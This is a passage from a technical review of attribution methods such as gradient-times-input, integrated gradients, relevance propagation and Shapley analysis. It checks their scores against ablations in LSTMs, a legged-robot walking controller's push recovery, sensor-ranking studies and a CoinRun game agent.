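Gradient-times-input and the signal-take-all rule were nearly tied on the arithmetic tasks, but here they are 31 points apart, probably because words interact. "Never" can reverse the effect of a positive word that follows it, so the gradient at the original sentence poorly predicts the effect of removing either word.

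The reference of 100 comes from the same kind of deletion that the test performs, so it isn't a ground truth. The test therefore measures how well an easily computed score predicts the effect of an intervention. Researchers need the same kind of prediction when they choose which hidden units to ablate, so the result of 66 is moderately encouraging. It is much better than chance, though another method does clearly better with the same single backward pass. However, the result comes from one sentiment classifier, and the scores are for words rather than hidden units.

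### LSTMs built by hand

It is not entirely certain how a trained network solves its task, so Hao (2020) set the weights of LSTMs by hand in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. One LSTM decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single cell is a counter that rises by 0.46 for each a and falls by 0.46 for each b, while all the gates stay open. On this network, gradient-times-input correctly gives every a the same positive score and every b the negative of that score.

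The ranking of these scores within a string is right, but scores from different strings aren't comparable. With Hao's weights, each a in "aaab" scores 0.18. In a string of ten a's, each scores 0.00015, because the counter has reached the flat part of the tanh curve, even though the output has risen from 0.73 to nearly 1. A researcher who averaged a unit's scores over many pushes would have the same problem, because the saturated moments would count for almost nothing.

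Hao also built two LSTMs that detect certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. One uses seven counters. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and rewrites its memory at each step. Both networks solve the task perfectly, yet all five attribution methods in the study, including gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation, made mistakes. In the string "aacb", for instance, they highlighted the irrelevant c or missed one of the a's in at least one of the two networks.

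Whether some of these scores are mistakes depends on how the correct score is defined. Hao expects a nonzero score for every letter that belongs to a matching pair. But deleting either a from "aacb" leaves "acb", which still contains the pair, so a score of zero would correctly predict the effect of removing one a. The same problem arises when one hidden unit can compensate for the loss of another.

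The study also found that gradient-times-input can give noticeably different scores for nearly identical networks. Two networks that compute the same function over continuous inputs have the same derivatives, but letters are discrete. Networks can therefore agree on every possible string and still have different slopes between the letters, where no input ever falls. The adding task avoids this problem because its inputs vary continuously. Most of a robot's sensor readings do too, but foot-contact signals are either on or off, so their gradients are less trustworthy.

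### Signals that arrive early

The adding task covers at most 14 steps, which is 0.28 seconds of walking at 20 milliseconds per step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested longer sequences in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They filled series of 100 features over 100 time steps with random noise, then added 1 to a block of features for one class or subtracted 1 for the other. The block came early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100), and the network had to tell the two classes apart.

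Their score was the absolute gradient of the output, which they call saliency, not gradient-times-input. The result still matters for gradient-times-input because multiplying by the input can't restore a gradient that has vanished. They measured success with the weighted Jaccard similarity between the input's absolute values and its saliency, which adds up the smaller of the two values at each position and divides by the sum of the larger ones.

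"Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks" compares several LSTM designs. One uses max pooling, which takes each hidden unit's largest value over all time steps before classifying. The paper's own design, input-cell attention, feeds the LSTM a learned weighted mix of all inputs so far instead of only the latest one, which gives the gradient a short route to early time steps.

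| Network | Early: accuracy, similarity | Middle: accuracy, similarity | Late: accuracy, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The early block can't test attribution in the standard LSTM because the network hadn't learned to use that block. Its accuracy was 53.4%, close to chance for two classes. The middle block is a better test because the network was 98.6% accurate there and the similarity was still zero.

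However, these scores alone are weak evidence that early signals vanish. The similarity measure compares absolute sizes, so a map with the right pattern but small values scores close to zero, and noise outside the block lowers the score of even a perfect map. The network with max pooling also scores about 0.002 wherever the block is, which fading over time can't explain.

The brain-scan experiment is more convincing. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person was doing in a scanner, using recordings of the task and the rest period that followed. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the standard LSTM's gradient ranking came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs ranked highest by the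 input-cell attention network lowered it by 6%, so the standard LSTM relied more on those inputs than on the ones its own gradients ranked highest.

Signals fade much less if the forget gates stay close to 1, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* notes. This fits the good scores for the first number in the adding task. In a walking controller, fading affects unrolled scores but not current-step scores.

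### A chaotic system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues took their correct answers from a different source, the equations of the Lorenz-63 system. Their memoryless network has three hidden layers of ReLU units and predicts the system's state 0.25 time units ahead. The equations determine how the future state responds to a small change in the present one, and the researchers multiplied that derivative by the present state to get a reference for gradient-times-input. They also used the equations to build references for plain gradients and integrated gradients.

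Across 500 states, gradient-times-input correlated at 0.95 with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, one of them the epsilon rule. The epsilon rule did not match perfectly because ε was 0.1 instead of zero. A version that passes on only positive contributions in one layer correlated at only 0.68. Changing the rule in a single layer thus affected the scores far more than switching from gradient-times-input to the epsilon rule.

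Each type of score agreed best with its own reference. The attribution scores had the same sign as the matching reference in 90 to 100% of cases and the same sign as the other attribution reference in 65 to 76%. The gradient-times-input reference uses the same formula as the score but replaces the network's derivative with the true one, so any disagreement comes from the network. A good match therefore means that the network has learned the right derivatives, but it can't show that multiplying a derivative by the state is a good measure of contribution.

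The more useful finding is that the network's derivatives agreed least with the references in the stable lobes of the system's butterfly-shaped path, where its forecasts were most accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors hardly grow in the lobes, so a network with incorrect derivatives could still forecast well there. Near the crossing between the lobes, only a network with nearly the right derivatives can forecast well.

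Steady walking may be similar to the lobes. A controller can produce good torques along its usual cycle even if it responds oddly to unusual signals, which it seldom receives. Gradient-times-input would still compute the controller's derivatives correctly, since it explains the network and not the physics. An engineer who expects the scores to make mechanical sense could be disappointed, but the method would not be at fault.

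### Hidden units in activity classifiers

None of these tests checked the scores of hidden units, though Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025) did compute such scores in *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*. They trained 16,500 small networks to recognise sit-ups, walking and stair climbing from a smartphone's motion sensors, then applied the epsilon rule to the most accurate network of each of three types. These were an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has fewer gates than an LSTM and no separate cell state, and a non-recurrent network that filters a window of past readings. Each had ten hidden units. The LSTM was right 98.8% of the time, the GRU 97.3% and the filter network 95.7%.

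They summed each hidden unit's absolute relevance over all time steps and expressed it as a share of the total. An even split would give each unit 10%.

| Network | Sit-ups: lowest and highest share | Walking: lowest and highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Filter network | 2% and 26% | 1% and 19% |
| LSTM | 2% and 20% | 4% and 17% |
| GRU | 8% and 12% | 6% and 13% |

Navakauskas and Dumpis conclude that the GRU is probably more robust, because losing any one unit should matter less when the relevance is spread evenly. They didn't test this by removing units, which would have taken only ten more runs through the test data for each ten-unit network.

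The conclusion doesn't follow from the shares, because whether losing a unit changes the decision depends on the margin between the activities' scores, which the shares don't include. Suppose ten units each contribute 0.1 to the score for walking, and stair climbing scores 0.95. The relevance for walking is perfectly even, but losing any one unit lowers the walking score to 0.9 and changes the decision. Suppose instead that one unit contributes 0.5 of the score for walking and the best alternative scores 0.2. The relevance is now concentrated, but losing that unit doesn't change the decision.

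Calculating the shares from absolute values hides whether a unit supported or opposed the decision, and adding the scores over time can count a long-lasting memory again at each step. The analysis also covers only one network of each type, so the even spread could be an accident of that GRU's training rather than a property of GRUs.

### From inputs to hidden units

The correct scores for the inputs don't determine the correct scores for the hidden units. The two controllers below compute the same action, a = x, from the same sensor readings, x = 1 and y = 2.

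| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | h₁ = x, h₂ = y | h₁ = x + y, h₂ = y |
| Action | a = h₁ | a = h₁ − h₂ |
| Scores of x and y | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Scores of h₁ and h₂ | 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 |

The input scores are identical for both controllers, so they would both pass a test like the adding task. The hidden scores differ, but both sets are correct, because setting h₂ to zero changes nothing in controller A and raises the action from 1 to 3 in controller B. A task can therefore have known answers for its inputs while the answers for the hidden units depend on how a particular network learned it. The adding task can't test how hidden units are ranked, because the layer has only one cell.

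Arras and colleagues scored hidden units in one analysis. They multiplied the sentiment network's final hidden state by its relevance, plotted the sentences in two dimensions, and judged by eye whether they lined up by sentiment. They computed the relevance for each sentence's true class, so the label influenced the positions of the points.

Still, the input tests give some information about a controller's memory. In the adding task, the score of the first number must pass back through up to a dozen copies of the recurrent state. Gradient-times-input scored that number correctly, so the derivative can pass through an LSTM intact when the network's overall response is close to linear. Within a single step, post-LSTM units that feed a linear output layer do not need such a test. The doubtful cases are the pre-LSTM units and the cell states during a stumble, when gates may open or close quickly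 and the response may be far from linear.

LSTMs like Hao's would be good for testing those cases because their designer knows what each unit does. Hao scored only the input letters, but the same networks could show whether gradient-times-input ranks a counter that determines the answer above one that doesn't. In a trained walking controller, nobody knows in advance what each unit does, and the units also act through the robot's body, which none of these tests included. The only way to check the units' scores is therefore to change the units and see how the robot's behavior changes.

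## Ablation experiments on a walking robot's controller

Rush and colleagues scored the hidden units of a walking controller, ablated the highest-scoring ones, and counted how many simulated robots still recovered from a push. The robots were ANYmals, which have four legs with three motors each. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller received 176 observations. 140 were depth measurements of the ground beneath the robot, and the other 36 covered the body's velocity, rotation and orientation, the user's velocity commands, and the angle and speed of each joint. The signals passed through layers of 512 and 256 units and a 128-cell LSTM to an output layer that produced 12 torques.

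### The push and the hip reflex

Rush and colleagues trained four controllers: one on flat ground only, one on slopes, stairs and rough ground, one on flat ground with random pushes, and one with both the varied terrain and the pushes. They compared the controllers by pushing each robot sideways as it walked forward on flat ground, using a force of 3.5 times its body weight for 80 milliseconds. Such a push would give a freely sliding body a sideways speed of about 2.7 metres per second, which is faster than the 2 metres per second at which the robots walked in the later experiments.

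The controller trained on both terrain and pushes recovered in 54.1% of trials, averaged over pushes at different points in the stride. The terrain controller recovered in 3.6%, and the other two never did. In the successful recoveries, the right hind leg swung out to the right until its hip angle reached 150 degrees, which gave the robot a wider stance. The terrain controller made a similar movement, but its hip stopped at around 100 degrees and the foot didn't hold. Rush and colleagues call the movement a hip reflex, and they chose to explain the torque at the right hind hip.

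The random pushes in training never exceeded 0.24 body weights in any direction, so Rush and colleagues think the robot learned to recover mainly by stumbling on difficult terrain. But comparing only the forces exaggerates the difference between the training and test pushes. A training push lasted one second on average, and one second at 0.24 body weights transfers almost as much momentum as the test's 80 milliseconds at 3.5. The test is still harder because the robot has less time to respond. Better evidence for the role of terrain is that training with pushes on flat ground alone did not produce a robust controller.

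In the ablation experiments, the push came just as the left front and right hind feet touched the ground, which is a favourable moment for recovery. The intact controller recovered from such pushes 98% of the time in one part of the study and 100% in another. In one comparison, pushing the robot 200 milliseconds later reduced recovery from 98% to 5%. The ablations therefore show what breaks a recovery that almost always succeeds, but they don't show which units matter when the robot is already close to its limit.

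### Removing one sensor signal at a time

Rush and colleagues replaced one signal or group of signals with a fixed value and pushed the robot. Separately, they computed the sensor signals' gradient-times-input scores for the right hind hip torque during a recovery.

| Signal removed | Recovery | Change in normal walking | Score for the hip torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral velocity | 0% | more sideslip | strong at the start |
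| All 12 joint angles | 0% | none listed | not singled out |
| Roll rate | 12% | none | not singled out |
| Roll signal (sine of the roll angle) | 55% | none | contributes later |
| Depth measurements | 60% | none listed | not singled out |
| Forward velocity command | 68% | robot stops | not singled out |
| Vertical velocity | 75% | none | not singled out |
| Forward velocity | 78% | robot speeds up | not singled out |
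| All 12 joint speeds | 79% | none listed | not singled out |
| Pitch signal, pitch rate or yaw rate | 98–100% | none | not singled out |

Rush and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent. This is fair for lateral velocity and the roll signal, since both have notable scores and removing them does serious damage. But the match is loose, because removing the roll rate did far more damage than removing the roll signal, although they single out only the roll signal in the scores. They also give no correlation or ranking to show how well the scores predict the other rows.

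Some mismatch is expected because the scores concern one torque at one moment, while the recovery rate depends on all 12 torques over the whole stumble. The roll rate could matter mostly for other joints, or it could act through the LSTM's memory, which a score for the current reading leaves out.

The results also depend on the replacement values. Rush and colleagues describe the ablation as setting each signal to its mean, but they used zero for the velocities and rotation rates. When the robot walks straight, zero is close to the mean lateral velocity and roll rate but far from the mean forward velocity, which is about 2 metres per second. Setting the forward velocity signal to zero makes the robot accelerate, and Rush and colleagues observed that it eventually falls over from going too fast. Part of the loss in that row may therefore come from how fast the robot was moving when it was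 pushed.

Even a sensible replacement value gives the network false information. With the lateral velocity fixed at zero, the controller receives a reading of no sideways movement while its roll signals show the body tipping over. Such combinations were probably rare in training. A recovery rate of 0% shows that the controller uses the lateral velocity, but a controller trained without that sensor might have learned to recover from the roll signals alone.

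### The four highest-scoring hidden units

Using the same procedure, Rush and colleagues picked out hidden units 13, 56, 101 and 108 on the output side of the LSTM, whose scores differed most between normal walking and the first stride after the push. When they held all four at their averages over the gait cycle, recovery fell from 100% to 42%. If each figure comes from 100 simulated robots, as in their other recovery tests, chance would move the 42% by about 10 points either way, so the drop is far too large to be noise.

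They also ablated progressively larger sets of units in order of score and compared the results with ablating random sets of the same size. On the output side, the score-ordered ablations lowered recovery significantly more than the random ones. This comparison is the relevant test of a shortlist, because ablating almost any units will do some damage.

The ablation experiment is a weaker test of gradient-times-input than it appears. If the output layer is linear, as its description as a fully connected layer suggests, the score of post-LSTM unit j is its activation h_j times its output weight w_j. A researcher could compute the same ranking from the activations and output weights, without a backward pass. The experiment shows that large changes in these products identify useful units, but it doesn't show that the method works where a network is nonlinear.

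Comparing the scores with normal walking also deals with part of the reference-value problem. If n_j is the unit's activation at the same point of a normal stride, the difference in scores is w_j(h_j − n_j), which is the unit's exact share of the change in torque. The ablation used a different reference, the average m_j over the whole stride. At any one moment, holding the unit at that average lowers the torque by

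$$
w_j(h_j - m_j) = w_j(h_j - n_j) + w_j(n_j - m_j).
$$

The first term on the right is the response to the push, which the score measures. The second is the unit's ordinary rhythm, which the ablation also removes. Three hypothetical units, each with a weight of 10, show how much the score and the ablation's effect can differ.

| Unit | Average over the stride | Normal value at this point | Value after the push | Difference in score | Fall in torque if held at the average |
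|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |

Unit B responds strongly to the push, but its new value happens to equal its average, so holding it there changes nothing at that moment. Unit C doesn't respond to the push, but holding it at its average removes torque that the leg needs for ordinary walking. Holding a unit at its normal value for each point of the stride would remove only the response to the push. This is harder after a stumble, because the robot no longer keeps to its normal timing.

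At 2 metres per second the robot takes about 2.3 strides a second, so the first stride after the push covers about 22 control steps. Rush and colleagues don't specify whether they ranked the units by the largest difference over those steps, the average difference or something else. The choice could change whether a unit with a brief, large response ranks above one with a small, lasting response.

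### Seven memory cells that the scores mostly missed

Scores were less useful on the input side of the LSTM. Ablating the pre-LSTM cell states in order of score lowered recovery only a little more than ablating them at random. For the pre-LSTM hidden states, ablating in order of score did less damage than random ablation. Rush and colleagues treat the difference as insignificant for both groups.

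They therefore searched for important units by random sampling. In the first round they ran 400 trials, each with a different random set of eight units held at their averages. In each later round they added eight more random units to every set, until all 128 were fixed. They did this separately for post-LSTM hidden units, pre-LSTM hidden units and pre-LSTM cells. For each unit, they calculated the recovery rate among the trials in which it was fixed. An important unit should have a lower rate than the others.

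Cells 6, 13, 18, 54, 60, 73 and 94 stood out. When Rush and colleagues ablated these seven together, recovery fell from 100% to 3%. Random and score-ordered ablations reached a rate that low only when nearly all 128 cells were fixed. By their count, the scores had identified two of the seven.

The follow-up ablation is essential because the sampling is noisy. In the first round, each cell is fixed in only about 25 of the 400 trials. If the true recovery rate is 80%, the standard error for one cell is 8 percentage points, and with 128 cells a few will look bad by luck. Later rounds add data on each cell, but they also fix many other cells. The follow-up ablation tested the chosen set in fresh trials and found a recovery rate of 3%, which luck in the screening could not have produced.

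The sampling results also indicate that the seven cells can partly substitute for one another. A random set of 64 cells leaves all seven untouched less than 1% of the time, so if all seven were indispensable, recovery would have been below 1% with half the cells fixed. It stayed well above that, so the robot can apparently tolerate losing some of the seven but not all of them.

The shortlist included only two of the seven cells whose loss stops the recovery, which is a poor result, although it may be better than chance. Rush and colleagues plot the five highest-scoring cells. If those five were the shortlist, a random choice of five would include two or more of the seven only about 2% of the time. The scores would then contain some information about which cells matter, but a researcher who relied on them alone would have missed the other five.

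One number, 13, appears in both lists, and hidden unit 13 on the output side is computed from cell 13. This overlap alone is weak evidence that a single mechanism runs through the layer, because two random lists of four and seven numbers out of 128 share at least one number about 20% of the time.

### Possible reasons for the missed cells

Rush and colleagues point out that gradient-times-input differences were much smaller on the input side. They conclude that the units there aren't very involved in driving the right hind hip, and that the five missed cells support the recovery in some other way. They may be right, but the small scores are weak evidence, because an LSTM's structure tends to make these scores small.

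In a standard LSTM, the old value of a cell can affect the current torque only through that cell's own hidden unit. The score of cell j is therefore

$$
s_j = c_{t-1}\, f_t \,\big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big)\, o_t\, w_j ,
$$

with every quantity taken for that cell. In the first section's example, an old cell state of 2 became a new one of 1.6, with gates of f = 0.9 and o = 0.8. With an output weight of 1, the cell's score is 0.22. The hidden unit it feeds scores 0.74. Yet setting the old cell state to zero would lower the torque by 0.90, so the cell matters at least as much as its hidden unit, and its score is less than a third as large. Because of saturation, low cell scores are compatible with a strong effect on the hip.

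Another possible reason is that the scores cover a single step, while the ablations are sustained. The formula leaves out cell j's influence on other cells because that influence passes through the hidden state to the next step's gates and candidates. A cell could therefore control the timing of a response through other cells and still have a score near zero.

Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the recurrent state varies most during walking, then briefly displaced the state along them. Displacing it in the direction it was already moving caused a lasting shift in the timing of the gait, while the same displacement at right angles to the movement faded. A displacement along the fourth most variable direction had little effect. A small change in the recurrent state can thus alter the timing of every later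 step, even if it hardly changes the torque immediately. But the robot recovered from all three displacements, and each was tried only once.

The choice of output could also be the cause. A recovery needs 12 coordinated torques, and the study computes attributions for only one. Rush's doctoral thesis, *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), describes the front and rear outer legs both swinging out to stabilise the robot. A cell that mainly drives the front leg's hip would have a low score for the hind hip even if it were critical for recovery. This is the most natural reading of Rush and colleagues' explanation.

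Finally, holding the cells constant may damage the gait before the push arrives. Rush and colleagues began each ablation at the start of the trial. When they held every recurrent unit at its average, the robot still walked, but its speed dropped to 1.6 metres per second. Holding the seven cells constant may likewise change the robot's speed or posture, and a robot that is already unsteady will fall more often for reasons unrelated to its response to the push.

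Each of these explanations suggests a different experiment.

| Possible reason | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Hold each cell at its average for one step and compare the change in hip torque with its score |
| Effects on later steps | Score the cells with the network unrolled over the first stride after the push |
| Other joints | Score the cells for all 12 torques |
| Damage to normal walking | Hold the seven cells without a push, then hold them only from the moment of the push |

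Rush and colleagues report none of these experiments, so it is not yet known how much each reason contributes. An earlier study of reinforcement-learning networks, *Analysis of the Contribution and Temporal Dependency of LSTM Layers*, describes a method that would be a useful addition to the second experiment. The method first finds the LSTM cells that contribute most to the output, then checks whether gate activity comes before the rise in a cell's contribution, and by how long. A long delay in the walking controller would be evidence against relying on scores that cover a single step.

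### Crediting combinations of units

In *Causal localization of neural function*, Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues (2004) proposed multi-perturbation Shapley analysis for networks whose units interact. The method ablates units in many combinations and divides the network's performance among them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members.

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* sets up the game as follows. The players are the N units, and v(S) is the network's performance when the units in the set S are intact and the others are ablated. Imagine starting with every unit ablated and restoring them one at a time in some order R. Unit i's contribution in that order is the improvement when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

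$$
\gamma_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],
$$

where S_i(R) is the set of units restored before unit i.

Suppose a robot's controller has two redundant cells. The robot recovers 90% of the time with either cell or both, and 10% of the time with neither. Ablating one cell doesn't change the recovery rate, so single ablations give both cells a score of zero. Gradient-times-input may also give both a score near zero if their combined effect is saturated. The Shapley value averages each cell's contribution over the two orders in which the cells can be restored. The first cell restored adds 80 percentage points and the second adds none, so each cell gets 40, and together they account for the whole difference between 10% and 90%.

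Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches on a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced both its connections and their weights. When they silenced units one at a time, two of the inputs appeared to be the most important. Silencing a unit labelled 0, which also removed all 11 of its connections, including one back to itself, did little harm. But when they cut connections one at a time, cutting that self-connection did the most damage.

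The contradiction disappears if a unit with a broken connection sends misleading signals while a silenced unit sends none. Either way, single ablations gave inconsistent results for unit 0, whereas the Shapley analysis, based on 1,000 random orders, ranked it first. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs in which ablating a second element restored performance that the first ablation had disrupted. If high-scoring units in the walking controller tend to oppose one another, such interactions could explain why ablating its pre-LSTM hidden units in score order did less damage than ablating them at random. Nobody seems to have tested this.

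The game-playing network averaged only 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player, so its interactions may not resemble those of a capable controller. The Shapley value is one reasonable definition of a fair share rather than a ground truth, and it averages over many states in which most of the network is disabled.

For larger networks, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced versions of the method that need only a sample of the combinations. It demonstrated them on evolved food-foraging controllers with up to 100 neural elements, not many fewer than in Rush and colleagues' LSTM layer.

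The analysis would now take only a modest amount of computing, since 1,000 random orders of 128 cells require about 128,000 simulated pushes. Rush and colleagues trained their controller on 4,096 robots in parallel, so this amounts to 32 batches. Noise is a bigger problem, because the values of all 128 cells must add up to at most 100 percentage points, or 0.8 per cell on average, while running a single trial at each step leaves a standard error of up to 2.2 points per cell. The analysis could identify a cell with a value of 10 points, but it would need far more trials to rank the many cells with small values.

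Rush and colleagues' random sampling is close to this procedure. They also ablated units in random orders, but eight at a time, and they averaged recovery rates instead of the changes from one round to the next. Recording those changes and ablating one cell at a time would make their experiment a Shapley analysis. It would also show how much each of the seven cells contributes to the 97-point loss, which their joint ablation can't show.

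### How far the causal claim goes

Rush and colleagues describe the drop from 100% to 42% as confirming a causal relationship between neural activity and behaviour. Ablation is an intervention, so the experiment shows that holding these four units fixed makes the robot fall more often. They propose a more specific mechanism, in which the units respond to the push, their response drives the hip torque, and the torque makes the robot recover. To check the middle step, they would have to measure the hip's movement with the four units held fixed, but they report only whether the robot recovered.

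They also call the units necessary for robust recovery, but "important" would be more accurate, because 42% of the robots recovered without them. To test whether the units are sufficient, one could record the activations of all four during a recovery and insert them into a robot that nobody has pushed. If the right hind leg then swings out, the units can trigger the reflex. If it doesn't, they probably contribute to a response that also needs other signals.

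The ablation's effects also depend partly on where the units are. All the torques come from the 128 post-LSTM units, so fixing all of them would make the torques constant and the robot could not walk, whatever the units had learned. The torques don't depend entirely on the pre-LSTM units, because current observations can still reach the torques when the memory is fixed. Rush and colleagues found that recovery is most sensitive to ablation on the output side, but this ordering would be likely in almost any LSTM controller, so it is weak evidence about how much the recovery depends on memory.

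The comparison between scores and ablations is also limited because Rush and colleagues ran it on only one trained controller. In an earlier paper, *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) explain that their software can run hundreds to thousands of simulated robots at once from a single trained policy. The robots in a batch face different circumstances but have the same weights, so a batch of 400 gives a precise recovery rate for that network and no information about any other. If the controller were retrained from different random weights, there would be no reason to expect unit 13 to play the same part, and the scores might identify six of the important cells or none.

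Training can greatly change how such a controller works. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, from the same group, compared LSTM controllers with a memoryless one. The memoryless controller recovered better than either LSTM controller when training included no pushes, but an LSTM controller became the most robust of all when pushes were added. The paper also reports that fragile controllers kept walking with their recurrent state set to zero, and interprets this as a sign that they relied less on memory. But the robust controller in the 2024 study also kept walking with its recurrent state held at the average. The difference between zero and the average may matter here, as may the difference between the networks. Either way, a robot's ability to walk without its memory doesn't show whether it can recover from a push without it.

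Rush's thesis, from the same week as the 2024 article, reports that the hip response appears across various robot bodies, so the reflex is less likely to be a quirk of one simulated machine. However, this finding concerns only the movement, which different networks can produce with different units. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the score-ordered ablations on a second walking controller.

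*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) takes a different route to interpretable units. Its controller, for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, has a recurrent core of 3,609 units and 101,263 connections. The units are labeled from a connectome, a map of the connections in an animal's nervous system, and the study traces pathways through the network by intervening on them. The labels let a researcher choose a group of recurrent units to ablate before computing any scores, much as Rush and colleagues could with the sensors. A group may not do in the robot what it does in the fly, so researchers still need to test the choice by intervention.

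## Attribution studies of other reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have applied attribution to walking robots, video-game agents and a simulated human arm. Some of these studies cover many more trained networks than Rush and colleagues' ablation experiments, but they mostly use methods related to gradient-times-input, and they mostly score inputs. They therefore provide better evidence about which sensor signals or on-screen objects a controller needs than about its recurrent units.

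### Ranking a walking robot's sensors

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. The controller had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and no memory. It took 64 numbers as input, in nine groups: joint angles, joint speeds, joint torques, foot positions, foot contacts, and the body's position, linear velocity, rotation rate and orientation. It output 12 target joint angles 25 times a second.

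They scored the inputs with integrated gradients, using 25 points and a reference value of zero. The score of input i at one time step was

$$
G_i = \sum_j \left|\, x_i \cdot \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{25}\,x\right) \right| ,
$$

where a_j is the j-th action. The absolute value discards the sign, and the sum combines all the joints. Hidden units received no scores.

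To rank the signals, they subtracted the average score over all signals and time steps, set negative results to zero, and added up the rest. Subtracting the average exaggerates the differences between signals. For example, four signals with steady scores of 3, 2, 0.9 and 0.1 average 1.5. Their shares of the total are 50%, 33%, 15% and 2% before the subtraction, and 75%, 25%, 0% and 0% after it. Joint angles, orientation, linear velocity and rotation rate received about 80% of the total importance, but some of that concentration comes from the subtraction.

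The check was to train new controllers with only the top-ranked signals.

| Skill | Sensor signals kept | Performance compared with all signals |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | joint angles, orientation | 94.7% |
| Trotting | joint angles, orientation, linear velocity | 99.1% |
| Bounding | joint angles, orientation, linear velocity, rotation rate | 93.7% |

Controllers trained on the five low-ranked groups of signals hardly moved forward, reaching 11.7% of the full controller's speed when trotting and 5.9% when bounding. One controller trained on the low-ranked signals got up about as well as the others, although training with those signals succeeded much less often.

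These are strong results for choosing sensors, but the controllers being compared also differed in their starting poses. The full controllers started each training run in a random pose, while the controllers with selected signals started from poses the researchers had designed for each skill. Some of the performance may therefore come from the better starting poses.

Retraining also differs from ablation because it tests whether the selected signals contain enough information to learn the skill, not whether the original network used them. Foot positions, for example, follow from the joint angles by geometry, so a new controller can manage without them even if the original one relied on them heavily. The low-ranked groups contain much of the same information as the joint angles, so the failure of controllers retrained on those groups to trot and bound is better evidence that the body's orientation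 and velocity matter than that the top-ranked joint angles do.

The reference value of zero could also have raised the joint angles in the ranking, since the A1's knees bend only between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees and never reach zero. Yu and colleagues don't report the ranking with any other reference value.

For trotting and bounding, the controller also received a clock signal, two numbers that gave the phase of the stride. When Yu and colleagues included this signal in the scores, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any group of sensors. Rush and colleagues' controller had no clock input, so it had to get its timing from the sensors or from its recurrent state. A ranking of sensors alone could therefore miss much of what drives its gait.

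### Editing a game-playing network

In 2020, researchers applied attribution inside the network of an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent must reach a coin while dodging enemies and buzzsaws. Its network had no memory and computed both an action and a value, which estimates the agent's chance of reaching the coin.

The researchers scored the detectors in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Each channel in such a layer applies one detector at every position in the image. They considered gradient-times-input but chose integrated gradients with ten points. They mainly explained the network's value output, which predicts the chance of success, so a negative score meant that a detector lowered that prediction, not that it opposed a jump.

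They then grouped the scores into a few features, most of which were close to a single channel, and looked at the images that activated each one. To test two of the features, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored them. This is nearly the same as setting a channel to zero. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
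|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often but avoided enemies just as well as before. Removing the other feature also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can change direction during a level.

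Removing the feature caused only 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Attribution also found only part of the mechanism in Rush and colleagues' robot, which still recovered in many trials without its highest-scoring units.

The experiment is better evidence for what the two features detect than for the size of their scores. The researchers chose the features partly because example images made their meaning clear. A good test of the scores would also need edits to low-scoring features and to random ones for comparison, which the researchers didn't make.

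Some scores also had an unexpected sign. In one image, the buzzsaw feature raised the value at one position and lowered it at a neighbouring one. The researchers' best guess was that training had split an effect between signals that occur together. For instance, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so a network could add 1% to the value for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and play equally well either way. Training could split an effect in the same way between a robot's hidden units that rise and fall together, so a negative score for one of them need not mean that it inhibits the movement.

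### Relevance during training

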